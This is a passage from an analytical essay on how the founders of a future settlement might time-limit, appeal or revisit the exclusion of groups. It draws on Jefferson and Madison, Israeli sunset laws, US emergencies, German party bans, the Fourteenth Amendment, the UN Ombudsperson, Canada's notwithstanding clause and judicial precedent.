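Madison replied five months later in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted that it would work. He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision would stir up factions that might not otherwise exist. If people failed to act before the constitution expired, they would have no government. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would end with the laws that supported them, and property would lose value as the date came closer.

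Jefferson argued that the obstacles to repealing a law make repeal a poor protection against oppression. Madison's best reply is that the same obstacles also block renewal, so if Jefferson is right, renewal is a poor protection against anarchy. In the servitude case, a determined faction might stop the founders' descendants from renewing the exclusion in time. Servitude would then become legal even though most people still opposed it.

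Madison also argued that the dead have claims on the living. He reasoned that people who inherit improvements owe something to those who made them, and that a debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits later generations too. A promise to review an exclusion also binds people not yet born. Under Jefferson's rule, a promise to hear the hereditary priests in two hundred years, and to keep a reserve for them until then, would lapse after 19 years along with everything else.

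Finally, Madison thought that people who do not object to a law can be taken to accept it. This argument is reasonable for citizens who could object, but much weaker for people who have no vote or have not been born.

Much of this disagreement comes down to how well renewal votes separate good exclusions from bad ones. With a 19-year term, an exclusion comes up for renewal ten times in two centuries. Suppose that people renew a justified exclusion 95% of the time and an unjustified one 75% of the time, and that each vote is independent of the others. The chance of surviving all ten votes is

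0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for a justified exclusion, and 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% for an unjustified one.

The short term removes nearly all the wrongful exclusions but also loses four in ten of the rightful ones. With a 50-year term there are only four votes, so 81% of the rightful exclusions survive, but so do 32% of the wrongful ones. If people renew everything 99% of the time without much thought, both kinds have a 90% chance of surviving even ten votes, and the sunset clause achieves almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but they suggest checking the historical record for whether temporary measures end and whether the ones that end are the ones that should.

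### Intelsat's interim agreements

MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea in Forethought's series on better futures. He proposes that any major new law or institution should need reauthorisation after some period, such as 20 years. He thinks this makes most sense for decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make well, including how to use resources in space. His main precedent is Intelsat, the satellite project that began under interim agreements.

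Those agreements heavily favoured the United States, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025). They gave it 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the Americans had a veto but usually needed some European support. In return for agreeing quickly, the other countries got a commitment to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, capping the American share at 40% and transferring management of the system from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat itself.

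So the strongest party gave up much of its power, as it had expected to. But besides setting a time limit, the interim agreements required the American government to convene the talks and Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives first. The project continued throughout the talks, so Madison's fear of a gap between governments did not come true.

The other countries also had some bargaining power. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and the satellites were of little use without ground stations abroad. An excluded group might have nothing the others need. A duty to renegotiate could still help it, but somebody else would probably have to insist on holding the talks.

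### Israel's temporary laws

Bar-Siman-Tov's study of temporary laws in Israel's Knesset, which he summarises in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, covers a much larger sample. Temporary laws made up 3.49% of the legislation passed by the first Knesset and 15.41% of that passed by the 19th. Most of the temporary laws had expired, contrary to the usual suspicion.

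*שעתן היפה של הוראות השעה* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) is a later count of temporary laws among all Israeli laws from February 1949 to June 2018. It classes a law as temporary if its title contains "temporary provision", the label the government and the Knesset use. This method misses a few time-limited laws without the label, but it leaves little room for argument about which laws to include. The Knesset passed 23 temporary laws in its first decade and 172 in its seventh, slightly more than in its first four decades together.

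Use of temporary laws then rose sharply during the pandemic and a long political crisis. Kotler Hadari reports in *The political turmoil* (2020) that 50 of the 74 laws the Knesset passed in the first eight months of that year were temporary.

The finding that most temporary laws expire is good evidence against the view that they never do, but it covers very different kinds of law. The first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker of the Knesset exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad, and nobody had any reason to extend it once he was home. A law can also expire after several extensions, or because the Knesset has replaced it with a permanent one.

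The laws that Kotler Hadari describes as repeatedly extended tend to give somebody a continuing benefit. One, dating from 2011, allows local authorities to collect a security levy, and a Knesset committee was discussing another extension in 2020. Another lets security guards take their guns home after work. The public security minister, acting alone, had extended it for five years, although campaigners complained that nobody was collecting data on its effects. At a hearing in August 2020, a Supreme Court judge asked the state's lawyer how long a temporary provision remains temporary.

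Emergency measures also outlasted their original end dates. The Knesset let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days to fight COVID-19, then extended this until January 2021. A rule that let detainees attend court hearings by phone or video was supposed to last a few weeks, but the government extended it for a year.

An exclusion looks more like the guards' guns than the president's trip, because the neighbours would go on benefiting from the priests' absence. The founders should therefore not be very reassured that most Israeli temporary laws expire.

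### Emergencies renewed every year

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 tried to limit US presidents' emergency powers. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, an undated fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, lists three safeguards. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature.

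In practice, presidents have routinely renewed emergencies without any deliberation in Congress. According to the fact sheet, more than 40 are still in force, the oldest from 1979. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can end an emergency only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It has effectively ended only one. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

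The number of old emergencies makes the record look slightly worse than it is. Goitein explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that presidents have long treated one emergency law, on economic powers, as an ordinary way to impose foreign sanctions. Outside that law, they declared only five emergencies before 2019, and all five followed sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the renewals are therefore probably decisions to continue a foreign policy, which Congress has largely accepted. But the same history shows that an emergency power can become a normal tool, which nobody then expects to end.

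Goitein also shows how a leader may try to get around a stricter time limit. In 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency if Congress did not do so, although none of the 137 emergency powers available to him covers the city's police. Founders who limit how long an exclusion can last would need to stop later officials from reintroducing it under another name.

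Whether a power lapses also depends on which part of the arrangement has the expiry date. A 1948 Israeli law made ministers' emergency regulations expire after three months but set no time limit on the state of emergency that allowed ministers to make them. Kotler Hadari reports that the state of emergency was still in force in 2020. The founders could similarly put an expiry date on each rule against the priests but forget to put one on the power to make such rules.

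### When the measure excludes people

In 2003, the Knesset passed a temporary law barring Israelis from reuniting in Israel with family members from the occupied territories. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit describe how the judges who reviewed it disagreed about whether its temporary status made it more acceptable. In the 2006 ruling, Justices Cheshin and Rivlin treated this status as a point in the law's favour. When the court reviewed the law again in 2012, Justice Arbel thought the temporary status might instead be a sign that the restriction was disproportionate.

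Arbel's view seems more persuasive after nine years. A couple barred from living together for that long do not get the time back, whatever the law is called. Bar-Siman-Tov gives Kotler Hadari a more extreme example, a law that lasts only two months but punishes theft by cutting off a hand, which is a permanent injury. But losing a driving licence for a month is much less serious than losing it for life.

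By this test, excluding the priests for a year would be mild, but excluding them for fifty years would take most of an adult life from everyone who wanted to live in their society. Repeated one-year exclusions could add up to the same thing, so reviewers should count the whole period since the exclusion began, not just the extension under review.

Expiry also suits some exclusions of people better than exclusions of values. A lustration law bars officials of a fallen regime from public posts. As the officials grow old and their networks break up, the reason for the law fades at a fairly predictable rate. A belief in inherited servitude need not fade in this way, because children can adopt it from their parents or from a book. It may be sensible to review the exclusion of that belief after fifty years, but the passage of time is not in itself a reason to end it.

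### Does a sunset make a harsh measure easier to pass?

*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) reports that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses pass significantly more often than government bills in general, perhaps because governments use them in urgent bills that most people support anyway. But Kotler Hadari reports that some Knesset members openly said they would support a law as a temporary provision and oppose it as a permanent one.

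In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis about a proposal to let the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, about 60% approved a new measure when it was temporary and 55% when it was permanent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 11% of those who refused the measure accepted it when the researchers then offered a shorter period.

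A second experiment gave a similar result. About 11% of those who rejected an open-ended measure accepted it if it was limited to six months. They made up only about 5% of everyone asked in that group, but that could decide a close vote.

In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the options together. About 39% rejected the measure, 44% chose one of the temporary versions and 17.5% approved it permanently. Motsenok and colleagues conclude that temporary measures win more approval when people can compare them with the alternatives. But 61% accepted the measure in some form, hardly more than the 60% who had accepted a temporary version on its own in the first experiment. Support for making it permanent fell from 55% to 17.5%. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but the temporary option seems to have attracted far more people who would otherwise have approved the measure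 permanently than people who would have rejected it.

If that is right, a sunset clause makes a harsh measure a little easier to pass and much less likely to be permanent from the start. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens at renewal, where the results are less encouraging. In the first experiment, 59% approved of the measure when it was new, but 75% approved when they heard it was already in force, although the researchers had not told anyone that it worked. Approval was about the same whether the measure had been in force for six months or five years.

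The participants were members of the public answering questions about one policy in one country. Legislators might behave differently, but in the case studies of counterterrorism laws that Motsenok and colleagues cite, they often extended the laws without further deliberation, and when they let one end, it was often because of outside political events. So a founder who would never agree to exclude the priests permanently might accept a ten-year exclusion as a compromise, and then find that everybody treats it as normal when the ten years are over.

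### What decides whether a measure ends

Temporary measures are easiest to keep when one person can renew them. An American president can extend an emergency alone, as the Israeli minister could with the guards' guns. Gersen explains in *Temporary Legislation* that an ordinary American statute with a sunset clause ends unless both houses of Congress pass an extension, which the president can veto. POGO wants emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them, with another vote required every year. Either house could then end an emergency by doing nothing, whereas now ending one over the president's objection takes two-thirds of both houses.

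People may also renew a measure because they know too little to object. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that Knesset members sometimes receive the data only on the morning of the debate. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) argue that sunset clauses protect democracy only when they are well drafted and come with a substantial review. In the foreword, Philip Norton notes that renewal debates may be short and poorly attended, and that a sunset clause can make legislators less careful at the outset because they trust the later review to catch mistakes. One remedy is an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it votes.

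A review of the priests' exclusion would need evidence about the priests, how children fare in similar existing communities, and who has been using the land. Somebody would have to start collecting that evidence years before the vote.

The people who benefit from a measure usually work hardest to keep it. In 2001 Congress passed tax cuts that were due to end in 2010, and their Republican backers began attacking the expiry dates almost immediately, as Molloy and colleagues recount. Routine expiry has worked better in Australia, which since 2003 has applied a ten-year limit to nearly all legislative instruments. A later review found the system effective overall. Many such instruments probably have no organised supporters, so officials can let the obsolete ones lapse without opposition.

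If the neighbours had the priests' land, they would be like the backers of the tax cuts, and each extension could help them win the next, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". If a trustee held the land instead, the priests would still need someone to argue for them, because the people who lose from a temporary measure are often outsiders, like the family members who are barred from living in Israel and have no vote there.

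### Should each renewal need a larger majority?

Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure than to adopt it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman goes further and proposes that each extension of emergency powers should need a larger majority than the last. Under his rule, a government facing a real emergency can act quickly at first, but it must win over more of its opponents each time it wants to keep its powers.

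The experiment gives a rough idea of how large the first increase in the required vote should be. Being in force raised a measure's approval by about 16 points. If that applies generally, a measure that would get half the votes as a new proposal would get about 66% at renewal, and a two-thirds requirement would roughly cancel this advantage. The advantage was no larger after five years than after six months, so it does not justify raising the requirement again at the next renewal. Further increases would need a different justification, such as that a situation that has lasted ten years is probably not an emergency.

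That reasoning does not apply very well to values. Suppose the founders required 55% to adopt an exclusion, then 65%, 75% and 85% to renew it, and that 80% of people always supported it. The exclusion would end at the third renewal although nobody had changed their mind. This may be acceptable for emergency powers, because people regain their ordinary freedoms when the powers lapse. But if an exclusion of servitude lapses this way, a fifth of the population has in effect decided that other people's children may be born into servitude.

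So the founders need to decide what replaces a measure when it ends. A rising majority seems reasonable for limits on the priests' meetings or publications, since if those limits lapse, the priests would have the same freedoms as everyone else. If the exclusion of the priests' claim to land expires, the compromise could replace it, so that they receive their share but every child may leave. A minority could then end the exclusion without gaining any power over the children. The ban on inherited servitude would have to stay outside the sunset clause, so that a review could change it but it would not expire because people failed to vote.

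## How can an exclusion be appealed?

A permanent ban on inherited servitude may still draw the line in the wrong place, so people need a way to correct it. An appeal lets them ask for a correction without waiting for a set date, but its usefulness depends on the terms. If the hereditary priests could appeal only once a century, at their own expense, before a court of the neighbours who farm their land, they would have almost no chance of winning.

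### The terms of an appeal

The founders would have to settle at least five things:

1. Who may appeal. They could give the right to the excluded group alone, to any citizen, or to an official whose job is to look for mistakes.
2. How often anyone may appeal, and whether a second appeal needs new evidence.
3. Who hears the appeal, which might be a court, the legislature or an outsider with no stake in the land.
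4. Who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.
5. What happens meanwhile, including whether the exclusion stays in force and who holds the resources.

Frequent appeals give a bad case many chances to succeed. Suppose judges wrongly lift a justified exclusion in 1% of appeals, and appeals are independent. If a group may appeal after two years and then every year, it gets 199 appeals in two centuries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 86%. With one appeal every 20 years, the chance is only about 10%. Real appeals are not independent, since judges who have rejected an argument a dozen times will probably reject it again. But judges retire, and a patient group can wait for sympathetic ones. Requiring new evidence or a new argument for repeat appeals would remove most of this danger without making a group with a good new case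 wait 20 years.

The burden of proof should depend on which error is worse. In the earlier example, wrongly excluding the priests caused three times as much loss as wrongly including them, so on appeal the exclusion's supporters should have to show that the exclusion is at least 75% likely to be right. If wrongly including the priests caused three times as much loss instead, the priests should have to show that they are at least 75% likely to deserve a share.

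An appeal may succeed because the exclusion was wrong from the start, or because the excluded people have changed. Most real systems exclude people, and appeals often depend on whether the person is still dangerous. The second ground matters less when values are excluded, because a supporter of servitude who gives up the idea is no longer excluded and doesn't need to appeal. The servitude group would have to argue that its values deserve a share after all, which is much harder for a court to judge.

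### Forfeiting rights in Germany

The Nazis used free speech and elections to gain power and then abolished both. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore allowed the state to act against people who might try this again. Under Article 18, anyone who abuses certain freedoms, including those of the press, teaching and assembly, to fight the "free democratic basic order" forfeits them. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can order the forfeiture, and only if the federal parliament, the federal government or a state government applies for it.

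Under the *Act on the Federal Constitutional Court* (1993), the Court specifies which rights a person forfeits and may set a time limit of at least a year. It may also take away the rights to vote and hold office during the forfeiture. If the forfeiture is indefinite or longer than a year, the person can ask the Court to lift or shorten it after two years, and can ask again a year after each refusal. The body that applied for the forfeiture can also ask the Court to end it. If the Court rejects an application for forfeiture on its merits, nobody may bring another against the same person without new facts.

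On paper, this procedure is close to a model of a provisional exclusion, but there is almost no experience of how it works. Governments made only four applications in the Basic Law's first fifty years, and the Court rejected them all. It took eight years to reject the first, made in 1952 against Otto Ernst Remer, a former general who had helped lead a neo-Nazi party. It took five years to reject the second, against Gerhard Frey, the publisher of a far-right newspaper, and about four to reject the last two, against two neo-Nazis. Nobody forfeited any rights in these cases, so the route to restoration was never needed.

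The delays probably contributed to the failures. The Court asks whether someone is a danger now, and a man who was alarming in 1952 might have few followers by 1960. Prosecutors can also charge extremists with ordinary crimes, which is much quicker. This could partly reassure the founders, because a strict test at the start means fewer wrongful exclusions to correct later. But a test that takes eight years to apply would be little use against a fast-growing group.

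### Banning a party, or only cutting its funding

Article 21 of the Basic Law lets the Court ban political parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The Court banned Remer's party in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany in August 1956, almost five years after the government had applied. By then the Communists' share of the vote had already fallen, from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953. The Court held that it could ban a party for actively pursuing hostile aims, even if the party had no prospect of success in the near future. It dissolved the Communist Party, ordered the confiscation of its assets and prohibited replacement organisations.

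The Act gives a person who has forfeited rights a way to regain them, but it gives a banned party no comparable way back. The Court said in 1956 that its ruling would not prevent a communist party from standing in elections across a reunited Germany, but it has never lifted the ban. Instead, after talks with the justice minister, communists founded the German Communist Party in 1968. It had a new programme and nearly the same name as the banned party, and the authorities tolerated it.

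This worked well enough for the Communists, but tolerance is a poor substitute for an appeal. It depends on the government of the day, and it doesn't give the excluded group a ruling that the ban was wrong or that the group has changed. If the priests came back under a new name and their neighbours decided to ignore it, the priests could build a temple but could hardly feel secure in it.

The Court has since made party bans harder to obtain. In 2003 it stopped a case against the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) because state informants sat on the party's leading committees. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, but a ruling against a party needs two-thirds of the full panel of eight, so the other three could end the case. A second attempt failed in 2017. According to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*, the Court found that the party had unconstitutional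 aims but too little influence to achieve them.

In the same ruling, the Court indicated that the constitution could be amended to allow milder sanctions, according to a research note by the state parliament Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024). The federal parliament passed such an amendment in July 2017. Anticonstitutional parties can now lose their state funding even if they are too weak to ban. In 2019 the government and both houses of parliament asked the Court to apply this sanction to the NPD, which later renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"). In January 2024 the Court excluded the party from state funding for six years (Federal Constitutional Court, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*, 2024). DW notes that it was the first ruling of its kind.

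This is probably the closest legal parallel to denying a group a share while leaving it a voice. Die Heimat can still recruit members, publish and run in elections, but taxpayers no longer help fund it. The test also suits exclusions of values because it depends on what a party is trying to do, not on whether it is likely to succeed.

The exclusion can last longer than six years. If one of the original applicants asks for an extension before the six years are over, the party stays cut off until the Court decides. The first application took more than four years, so if an extension took as long, the exclusion would last ten years without any new finding against the party. The applicants are the government and both houses of parliament, all run by the party's competitors. Founders who copied this rule should at least give the court a deadline, and let the exclusion end if the court misses it.

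### Former Confederates and a two-thirds vote

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the American Civil War, barred people from federal or state office if they had sworn as officials to support the Constitution and then joined or aided the rebellion to protect slavery. The bar had no time limit, but Congress could remove it by a two-thirds vote of each house.

Former Confederates barred from office by the Fourteenth Amendment had to appeal to Congress, and the amendment gave Congress no test to apply. Congress responded to their petitions with bills clearing long lists of named people. In May 1872, it passed a general Amnesty Act. That was an election year, and a breakaway group of Republicans was campaigning for reconciliation. The Act cleared everyone except a few senior groups, such as people who had sat in Congress just before or during the war and former officers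 of the federal courts, army and navy. Only a few hundred men remained barred, and Congress cleared the last of them in 1898.

Some of the Confederacy's leaders soon returned to power. Alexander Stephens, its vice president, had left Congress in 1859, early enough to benefit from the Act. He returned to the House of Representatives in 1873 and became governor of Georgia in 1882. Wade Hampton, a Confederate general, became governor of South Carolina after the election of 1876, in which his armed supporters terrorised Black voters. Reconstruction was the postwar effort to rebuild the South with equal rights, and by the end of 1877, Democrats who opposed it controlled every state of the former Confederacy. From 1890, these states adopted constitutions and laws that took the vote from nearly all their Black citizens.

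The amnesty was only loosely connected to all this. Eric Foner's *Reconstruction* (1988), a standard history, puts far more weight on organised violence, the economic depression that began in 1873 and the North's fading willingness to intervene. The timing supports his account, since Democrats had regained control in Tennessee, Virginia and Georgia before the Act passed. Section 3 also barred men from office but not from voting, so it never stopped former Confederates from electing people who shared their views.

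Section 3 could not bar the next generation either. Benjamin Tillman, who led the campaign to take the vote from Black South Carolinians in 1895, was 17 when the war ended and had never held office under the old regime, so no version of Section 3 would have barred him. Founders who feared servitude would therefore need to protect its victims directly as well as bar its present leaders.

Still, the amnesty probably did some harm. It restored respected and experienced leaders, and southern Democrats may have taken it as a sign that Congress was losing interest. Historians can't easily separate the effect of that signal from the effect of the loss of interest itself.

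Congress could also have asked for something in exchange for the amnesty. Senator Charles Sumner tried to attach a civil rights law to it, but Congress passed the amnesty without it. Jefferson Long of Georgia, one of those in danger, had objected even earlier. In February 1871, in the first speech by a Black member of the House, he opposed a bill to ease the oath required of former Confederates who took office, warning that supporters of the old cause were still attacking loyal citizens. The bill became law anyway. A two-thirds requirement protects potential victims only if enough of the people voting care about them, so the founders would do better to make any return conditional on specific protections, such as a right to leave that works in practice for every child.

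### Getting off a sanctions list

The United Nations Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with ISIL and Al-Qaida. Those listed face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. A committee of the Council's 15 member states decides who goes on the list, and for years those listed had no independent body to complain to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the European Union had frozen his assets under the list without giving him the evidence or a fair hearing. The Charity & Security Network says the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 in response to complaints about the lack of due process.

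A review works roughly as follows:

1. A person on the list writes to the Ombudsperson. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, the request needs no lawyer and no particular format.
2. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and other sources.
3. Over about two more months, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, hears the answers and writes a report with a recommendation. Either stage can run two months longer.
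4. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. Someone who supported Al-Qaida in 2001 but has since broken with it can therefore succeed without showing that the original listing was a mistake.

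The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) reported that it had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024. Of the 102 that had completed the process, 71 had succeeded and 31 had failed, a success rate of about 70%. Two more removals followed in 2025, one in February (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025) and one in June (UN Security Council notice with the same title).

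This record shows that a committee of governments had left many people on its terrorist list whom it was willing to remove once someone independent had reviewed their cases. That doesn't mean 70% of all the listings were unjustified, because people with good cases are more likely to petition, and some of those who won had changed since they were listed.

The most useful feature is the rule about disagreement. Normally the committee acts by consensus, so any one member can block a removal. After a favourable recommendation, the members instead need consensus to keep the name on the list. The founders could adopt the same rule for the priests, so that an independent reviewer's finding would take effect unless every other party rejected it. Applying the rule to servitude itself would be reckless, because one mistaken reviewer and one sympathetic founder could end its exclusion.

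The office also has weaknesses. It covers only this one list, governments may withhold secret evidence, and the post was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. Its present mandate ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. If the exclusion is permanent but the appeal office needs renewing, opponents of appeals can end them by letting the office's mandate expire. The founders should therefore make the appeal body last at least as long as the exclusion.

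### Courts that can be overruled

Legal scholars distinguish strong from weak judicial review. Under strong review, as in the United States, a court can refuse to apply a law that violates rights, and the legislature can't reverse this by an ordinary vote. Under weak review, as in the United Kingdom, a court can declare that a statute violates rights, but the statute stays in force until the legislature changes it.

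Jeremy Waldron argues against strong review in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He points out that reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and that judges also disagree and settle the matter by majority vote. He sees no good reason to prefer the votes of a few judges to those of elected representatives. But he assumes a society with working democratic institutions, in which all adults can vote and most people take rights seriously, so his argument doesn't cover a group without a vote. If the founders deny the priests any say in the settlement, the argument gives no reason to let the legislature have the last word on the priests' appeal.

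Canada combines the two systems. Its courts can normally strike down laws that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But under section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", a legislature can make a law operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and equality, for renewable five-year periods. Legislatures used the clause only a handful of times in the three decades after 1985, according to *SCC rules Quebec’s Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* (Mach, 2026), but provinces have used it more often since 2018.

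The best-known use of the notwithstanding clause is in Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law that bars teachers, police officers and certain other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec invoked the clause before any court had ruled on the law. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, sees this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law.

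All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly invoked the notwithstanding clause, but they disagreed about whether there are limits on its use. According to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, three judges held that a legislature only has to meet the formal requirements. Three others thought there were further limits, including that a legislature could not use the clause to permanently impair or extinguish rights. Justice Martin left the point undecided. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026) describes this as a narrow majority against implied limits, but by Torys' count neither side had a majority, so the question may come back.

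Four judges, including Martin, also held that courts may declare that a law violates rights even while the clause protects it. Three of the four would have made one about Bill 21. Martin thought a declaration unnecessary because she would have struck down parts of the law under a separate guarantee of equality between men and women. The other three judges rejected declarations altogether, and the Court made none.

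Canada has therefore moved towards weak review for laws under the override. A court declaration under this kind of review would not give a teacher who wears a hijab a job, but it could influence voters and legislators before the next renewal. Quebec renewed the override in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. The English Montreal School Board led the court challenge, which took seven years and cost more than a million dollars. After the board lost, its chair told CityNews that it would keep lobbying members of the legislature (*Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law*, 2026).

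Political appeals sometimes work. CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* mentions that in 2022, after widespread public backlash, Ontario repealed a law it had protected with the clause. That law prevented school workers from striking, and powerful unions backed the workers. The teachers affected by Bill 21 are a small minority in Quebec, and voters re-elected the government that passed it.

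All seven judges struck down one part of Bill 21, the rule that members of Quebec's legislature must sit with their faces uncovered, because it violated the democratic rights in section 3 of the Charter, which the notwithstanding clause can't override. A Canadian legislature may therefore suspend someone's religious freedom for five years, but it may not take away her vote, or her seat if she wins one. The founders could sensibly copy this division. The legislature might reasonably make the final decision about the priests' land as long as the priests keep their votes, but if they lose their votes as well, they need a court that the legislature can't overrule.

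### Do antidemocrats keep a claim to take part?

The German, American and Canadian rules all leave open what an exclusion should aim for. Alexander Kirshner answers this in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), a book about how democracies may defend themselves against people who would abolish them. He argues that even these people keep a claim to participate in politics. A man who wants to end elections still lives under the laws and has interests in wages and schools like everyone else. His aims may justify stopping him, but he still has those interests.

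Kirshner concludes that democrats should intervene only to stop antidemocrats from violating other people's rights to participate, not to build a more perfect regime. They should also accept that even a justified exclusion makes a regime less democratic, take responsibility for that loss, and work towards a politics in which everybody can take part again. On this view, a permanent ban looks wrong even when a temporary one is right, because it rules out the excluded people's return.

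Rawls's point about intolerant sects suggests one objection to hearing an antidemocrat's appeal, which is that someone who would deny others a vote has no grounds to complain about losing his own. But he may still have an interest that others should respect. A thief can't easily complain when somebody steals from him, yet the police should still investigate. Other people also lose something when a party disappears, because they can no longer hear its arguments or vote for it.

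A more practical worry is that democrats who wait for a real danger may act too late, which is also a risk with interim containment. The German Court took the opposite risk in 1956, when it banned a party with little support, and moved closer to Kirshner's position in 2017. Neither approach is clearly safer, because small parties usually stay small, but a large one may be able to win the vote on whether to ban it.

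Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017) that deciding who counts as an enemy of democracy always involves an arbitrary choice, which those in power may abuse. This is a good reason for independent judges, narrow rules and frequent review, but a less convincing reason never to exclude anyone. Refusing to act also leaves some people at the mercy of others, as happened to Black voters in the American South after federal protection ended.

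Reconstruction also shows what can go wrong when the aim is to return excluded people to politics. Former Confederates came back, and their successors then pushed Black citizens out. Kirshner's principles also protect the people whose rights are under attack, so they would not require democrats to accept that. But an authority that readmits its former enemies must still be able and willing to intervene again years later, and the North was not.

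Kirshner's argument supports restoring the servitude group's vote much more strongly than granting it a share. The group's members live under the common rules of the settlement, so they have a claim to help make those rules. That claim doesn't entitle them to own a galaxy or to decide whether other people's children may leave. The group threatens none of the other founders' votes, so on Kirshner's principles it should probably never have lost its own. It does threaten the future votes of the servants' children, and that threat will remain as long as the group would use its land for servitude. The founders could therefore restore its vote at once and still refuse its appeal for the land.

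## When should a settled condemnation be overruled?

The servitude group may appeal for land again in every generation, and each new panel of judges will know that earlier panels refused. The judges must decide how much those refusals should count. Courts have long experience with this problem because they regularly hear arguments that an earlier court got the law wrong.

### Why courts keep decisions they think mistaken

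A precedent is a decision that judges follow in later, similar cases. Lawyers call this practice *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. Lower courts have to follow higher ones, but a country's highest court decides for itself when to follow its own past decisions. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* quotes the American justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly.

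One reason for courts to follow precedent is that people need to predict what the law will be. They sign contracts and buy houses relying on a rule, and may lose a great deal if a court changes it. Another is that two people with the same case should get the same result whichever judges hear it. A third is modesty. In *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, Burrows (2024), a member of that court, writes that judges who are all trying to find the correct answer may legitimately reach different ones. A judge who disagrees with her predecessors therefore has some reason to suspect that she is wrong.

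Without such restraint, a ruling could change back and forth forever. Suppose a panel hears the hereditary priests' claim every 20 years, and each panel independently has a 30% chance of favouring the priests. If every panel follows its own view, the ruling will change about four times in ten hearings, and the priests' families will have to move in or out each time. Now suppose a panel reverses the last ruling only if it finds that ruling clearly wrong, and 3% of panels do. The ruling will then change about once in 33 hearings, but a mistake by the first panel will last more than six centuries on average.

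### The tests for overruling

Until 1966 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, treated its own decisions as binding unless Parliament changed the law. That year the Lord Chancellor announced that the Lords would normally follow their past decisions but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so" (Gardiner, 1966). They would keep in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

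British judges have used this freedom sparingly. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the Lords explicitly relied on the statement before the Supreme Court replaced them in 2009, and three more in the Supreme Court by March 2024. In apparently the first, in 1972, the Lords ruled for a six-year-old who had wandered onto an electric railway through a broken fence, overruling a 1929 decision that landowners owed trespassers no duty of care. Burrows thinks judges should mainly ask how clearly wrong the old decision was, with hindsight, and how much disruption a change would cause. Anyone who wants the Supreme Court to overrule a decision must say so in advance, and at least seven judges then hear the case instead of the usual five.

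The United States Supreme Court set out a more detailed test in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992). The Court had to decide whether to keep *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The majority asked four questions:

1. Has the rule proved unworkable?
2. Have people relied on it so much that removing it would be unfair to them or damage society?
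3. Have later legal developments left it as a remnant of abandoned doctrine?
4. Have the facts, or people's understanding of them, changed so much that the rule has lost its justification?

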